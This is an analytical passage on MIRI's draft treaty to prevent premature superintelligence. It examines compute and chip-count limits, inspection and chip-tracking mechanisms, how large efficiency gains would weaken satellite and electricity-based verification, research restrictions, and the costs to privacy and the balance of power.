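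The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It contains the full text of a draft treaty, with commentary on each article. MIRI is a research organization that expects catastrophe if developers use present methods to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at all cognitive tasks.

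### The limits in MIRI's draft

| Activity | Limit | Rule above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model | 10^22 operations | Report in advance and get written approval from US and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement | 10^23 operations | Banned |
| Training a model | 10^24 operations | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine |
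| Owning a group of chips | 16 H100-equivalents | Keep the chips in a declared and monitored facility |

The ban on training starts at 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of the American states'. A run of that size costs around a million dollars, according to MIRI, and is smaller than the runs that produced DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. People could keep using both models. MIRI's researchers chose a low limit because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, and because algorithms will improve before any agreement takes effect, which the researchers expect to take a year or two.

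The limit on chips is meant to reinforce the limits on training. Sixteen H100s running at half their 8-bit peak would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. The draft also sets rules for counting operations in different number formats, which the EU and state laws do not. Each operation counts at least once, however few bits it uses, and operations on numbers longer than 16 bits count for more.

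A group of chips is also covered if it has more than 1,280 GB of memory, the total for 16 H100s. The eight desktop machines that could together hold Kimi K3 have a combined 1,536 GB, so they would probably have to move to a monitored site, even if their owner never trained a model.

An Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. A technical body under it would keep the registers and supervise inspections. Article V gives countries 120 days to find all covered groups of chips and move them into declared facilities, but the appendix on locating chips allows two years for groups of 16 to 100. The longer period seems more realistic, since Scher and colleagues expect groups below 100 to be quite hard to find.

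### A lighter regime

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) also describes a gradual path to the agreement. The early stages alone would be a much lighter regime than the full agreement. The United States and China would each track the AI chips within its borders and share limited information. They would then open secure channels between senior officials, periodically disclose the capabilities and hardware of their most consequential systems, and notify each other before major training runs. Binding limits on training would come later.

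*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, advises governments against starting with smaller steps because the situation is "already clearly out-of-hand".

The United States and China have taken a small step in this direction. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that in September 2026 they set up a dialogue on AI risks and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The announced wording mentions neither chips nor training runs. In November they agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions made with AI, but Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side explained how this would work.

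Some people in the AI industry also want verification. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government for a way to slow AI if necessary (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). Their letter calls for internationally coordinated tools to verify that a slowdown is happening (Fortune, 2026). The leaders of several top companies endorsed a slower pace in September, but *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists competition, profit and opposition from President Trump among the obstacles.

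Any deal also has to be acceptable to both the United States and China. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept one that keeps it permanently in second place. MIRI's draft gives China an equal veto and, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, gives up the American lead. Those terms should make it easier for China to accept but harder for the United States.

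### What inspectors would look at

Under Article VI, monitors would track each AI chip from the fabrication of its logic and memory, through packaging and sale, to its installation in a declared facility. A factory that could not be monitored would have to stop making AI chips. For chips already sold, governments would combine mandatory reports from owners with several years of sales records from chipmakers and server companies.

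*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also suggests reviewing documents from companies that supply other data-center equipment, and checking a building against its design, which the International Atomic Energy Agency already does at nuclear sites. Inspectors could install cameras to confirm that nobody adds or removes chips.

Satellites can find large data centers by their size, heat and electrical substations, and grid data can reveal unusual demand. Governments would then send inspectors to suspicious sites. Article X requires a country to admit them within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the Executive Council has to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. The draft's main safeguard against this is that both countries would keep using their own intelligence services. A refusal would also look suspicious,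 though the other side still wouldn't learn from it what was in the building.

Scher and colleagues rate how useful each kind of evidence would be for checking on another country. The table's last column gives an estimate of how useful that evidence would still be if chips and the equipment around them became 100 times as efficient.

| Evidence | Smallest group of chips for which it is very useful (H100-equivalents) | After a 100-fold gain |
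|---|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial images | 10,000 | Very useful only from about 1 million |
| Electricity use | 10,000 | Very useful only from about 1 million |
| Inspections | 100 | Still reliable on site, but with fewer clues about where to go |
| Production and sales records | 16 | Little change if each chip does the same work as before |
| Whistleblowers | 16 | Little change |

### What a 100-fold gain does to each kind of evidence

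After a 100-fold gain in performance per watt, the work of a 100-megawatt site would need only one megawatt, about the demand of a large office building. Heat output would fall in the same proportion. The building could shrink by an even larger factor; AMD, for example, projects that two racks will replace 570.

The effect on verification depends on the size of the site:

| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Power of the chips, using H100s | After a 100-fold gain |
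|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 70 MW | 700 kW |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 7 MW | 70 kW |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 700 kW | 7 kW |
| 100 | 117 days | 70 kW | 0.7 kW |
| 16 | 2 years | 11 kW | 0.1 kW |

A group of 16 chips draws no more electricity than a few homes do at busy times, so it can't be found through its electricity use even now. More efficient chips would make larger sites harder to detect too. Today a site that could train a banned model in about a day draws several megawatts, and Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find it. With chips 100 times as efficient, such a site would draw 70 kilowatts. To draw as much power as 10,000 H100s do now, a site would need a million H100-equivalents, two thirds of the capacity of today's largest AI data center.

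Part of this loss has already happened. For 8-bit work, about 1,130 Rubin chips match 10,000 H100s, and they draw 2 to 2.6 megawatts instead of 7.

Electricity data would still help at declared sites, where inspectors could compare a site's power draw with the work its operator reports, but they would need to know which chips were running. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that a mix of older, less efficient chips and newer ones makes one such check difficult.

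Efficiency gains weaken factory records much less, because someone still has to make the efficient chips, and only a few companies can make advanced ones. The effect depends on how designers use the gain. If they keep each chip's speed and cut its power, a training run needs as many chips as before and the records are just as informative. If they instead make each chip 100 times as fast at the same power, each chip missing from the records can do 100 times as much computation.

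Suppose that monitors lose track of one in 10,000 of 5 million chips, or 500 chips. Those chips would need 23 days to perform 10^24 operations if they were H100s, but less than six hours if they were 100 times as fast. Records would have to be 100 times as accurate to give the same assurance, and the large number of smuggled chips in China shows that current records are far from that accurate.

Records would also become less useful if efficient chips could be made without advanced factories. The draft defines AI chips as a subset of chips made with 28-nanometer or more advanced processes. An analog accelerator made with an older process, however efficient, would not count as an AI chip until the technical body changed the definition.

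### Lower limits and restrictions on research

The limit of 16 H100-equivalents is defined by computing capacity, so it would cover more hardware as chips got faster. Two Rubin GPUs already exceed it. Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming card counts as about 0.42 H100-equivalents, and a card 100 times as fast would count as about 42. Governments would then have to monitor individual gamers, stop sales of such cards or raise the limit.

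Better algorithms, by contrast, are a reason to lower the limit. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, as Scher and colleagues assume, the limit would have to fall from 16 H100-equivalents to one in about two and a half years to keep blocking the same capability. The technical body's director could lower it immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it.

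Lower limits are also harder to enforce. MIRI concedes that even groups of 16 H100s probably can't be monitored reliably. One reader of its explanation replied that a dangerous model might need only 10^20 operations, about 27 hours on a single H100, and that policy should not depend on enforcing a limit that low.

The draft therefore restricts research as well. Article VIII covers training methods that would greatly reduce the compute needed for advanced AI, improvements in AI chip manufacturing, and the design of "more performant or more efficient AI chips". The stated reason for including efficiency is that a data center using less electricity is easier to conceal. The article lets the technical body decide whether to prohibit a line of research or only monitor it, although the commentary calls the restrictions a ban.

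The restriction would stop or slow most of the work toward the targets set by AMD and AI+HW 2035. It would also require the US government to restrain research that its Department of Energy promotes through EES2. Data centers would keep using more electricity per operation than they needed to.

For the agreement, algorithmic progress seems more urgent than hardware progress. Algorithms improving threefold a year achieve a 100-fold gain in a little over four years, while chips improving by 40% a year take almost 14. Slower hardware progress would keep power use and buildings useful as evidence for longer, but it would not stop small groups of chips from becoming dangerous.

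Hardware research may be easier to police than AI research because chipmaking needs large organizations. Scher and colleagues count about a million employees at the main hardware companies and suggest monitoring the companies rather than individual employees. For AI research they propose interviews and employment checks, since the leading developers have only around 5,000 technical staff. A few researchers working on a new algorithm with ordinary computers would be much harder to notice.

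### Controls built into chips

Some of the monitoring could be built into the chips. Proposed features include reporting a chip's location, showing what kind of work it is doing, and letting an authority disable it remotely. Regulators could also limit the speed of the links between chips. With current methods, training needs much faster links than inference does, so a site with slower links could run finished models but not train large new ones.

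These controls do not depend on how much power a chip uses, so efficiency gains would not weaken them. They would become more useful as new chips replaced old ones, if manufacturers included them from the start. But a design that relied on slow links would fail if researchers learned to train models well without fast links, so the draft restricts that research too.

The features are not ready. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Onni Aarne and others that mechanisms able to resist a capable government would take two to five years to develop, and report seeing no significant progress since. Less secure versions might take months. Adding them to existing chips could take another one to two years, provided regulators already knew where the chips were. Owners can also decline software updates. Until the technology matures, the draft relies on inspectors with continuous physical access.

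Some critics think tracking old chips is unnecessary because new ones will soon provide most of the world's computing power. Scher and colleagues reply that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the world's stock. Their figures support this. At the rates in the table, 100,000 untracked H100s could reach the banned level in under three hours.

### Preparing for capabilities that spread anyway

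If governments can't find every capable group of chips, they can prepare for some dangerous capabilities to spread. Pilz and colleagues propose early testing and warnings, which would give defenders time to fix vulnerable software, protect infrastructure or improve their response to disease outbreaks.

Scher and colleagues support such work but think it is not enough, partly because threats such as biological weapons are so hard to defend against. Even where defenders eventually gain the advantage, attackers may have capable models before defenders finish securing their systems. Scher and colleagues also expect superintelligence to create kinds of attack that nobody can prepare for.

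The time available to prepare differs between threats. The six- to seven-month lag of open-weight models on cyber tasks is long enough to repair many known flaws but short for replacing old control systems in hospitals or power stations. Preparation does not depend on detecting chips, so a 100-fold gain in efficiency would make it more urgent but no less effective. It is also worth doing if MIRI is wrong about superintelligence, but would fail on its own if MIRI is right, so the disagreement is mainly about how dangerous the most capable models will be.

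### Cost, privacy and concentration of power

Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement would cost industry and investors money and delay useful AI. To limit these losses, the draft lets owners keep their chips and run existing models on them. Large data centers could stay where they are, and owners of smaller groups of chips would use them remotely, much as cloud customers do. Governments could also buy chips or offer cheap electricity to owners who move them. Developers would still lose the ability to train better general-purpose models, possibly for decades. Accepting that loss is reasonable if the chance of extinction is anywhere near the 10% that Scher and colleagues use as an illustration, but it would be a very large sacrifice if the danger is remote.

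To protect privacy, the draft has inspectors review training data on site, under supervision and with a log of what they see, and forbids them to take data away. More sensitive facilities could rely on automated checks. But Article X requires the technical body to give everything it receives or produces, unfiltered, to both the United States and China. The Chinese government would therefore receive American companies' chip registers and inspection results, and the US government would receive the same information about Chinese companies. Each side needs this information to trust the other, so the draft cannot offer much commercial secrecy between them.

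Monitoring researchers' jobs and interviewing them would extend surveillance to people who have done nothing wrong. Scher and colleagues point to existing controls on nuclear research and propose narrow legal powers and more transparency. They also argue that not restricting research now would lead to something worse, because continued progress would make ordinary computers dangerous and tempt governments to monitor them all. The gaming card shows that this concern applies to hardware as well as algorithms. The argument is weaker if the restrictions fail, since researchers would be monitored and governments would still be under pressure to monitor homes.

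The draft also gives two governments great power over everyone else. Either could veto any training run above 10^22 operations, and countries outside the agreement could not buy AI chips from its members. As a last resort, members could use cyberattacks or military force against a site they believed was developing superintelligence, and the Executive Council would review the attack afterward. Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is more dangerous, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave one to ten people in charge of it.

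That comparison depends on superintelligence being close. To a government that doubts this, the agreement would certainly concentrate power in order to prevent a concentration that is only speculative. The lighter regime of disclosure and advance notice avoids most of these powers, but it gives each side less evidence for checking the other's statements, and a 100-fold gain in performance per watt would remove some of that evidence.
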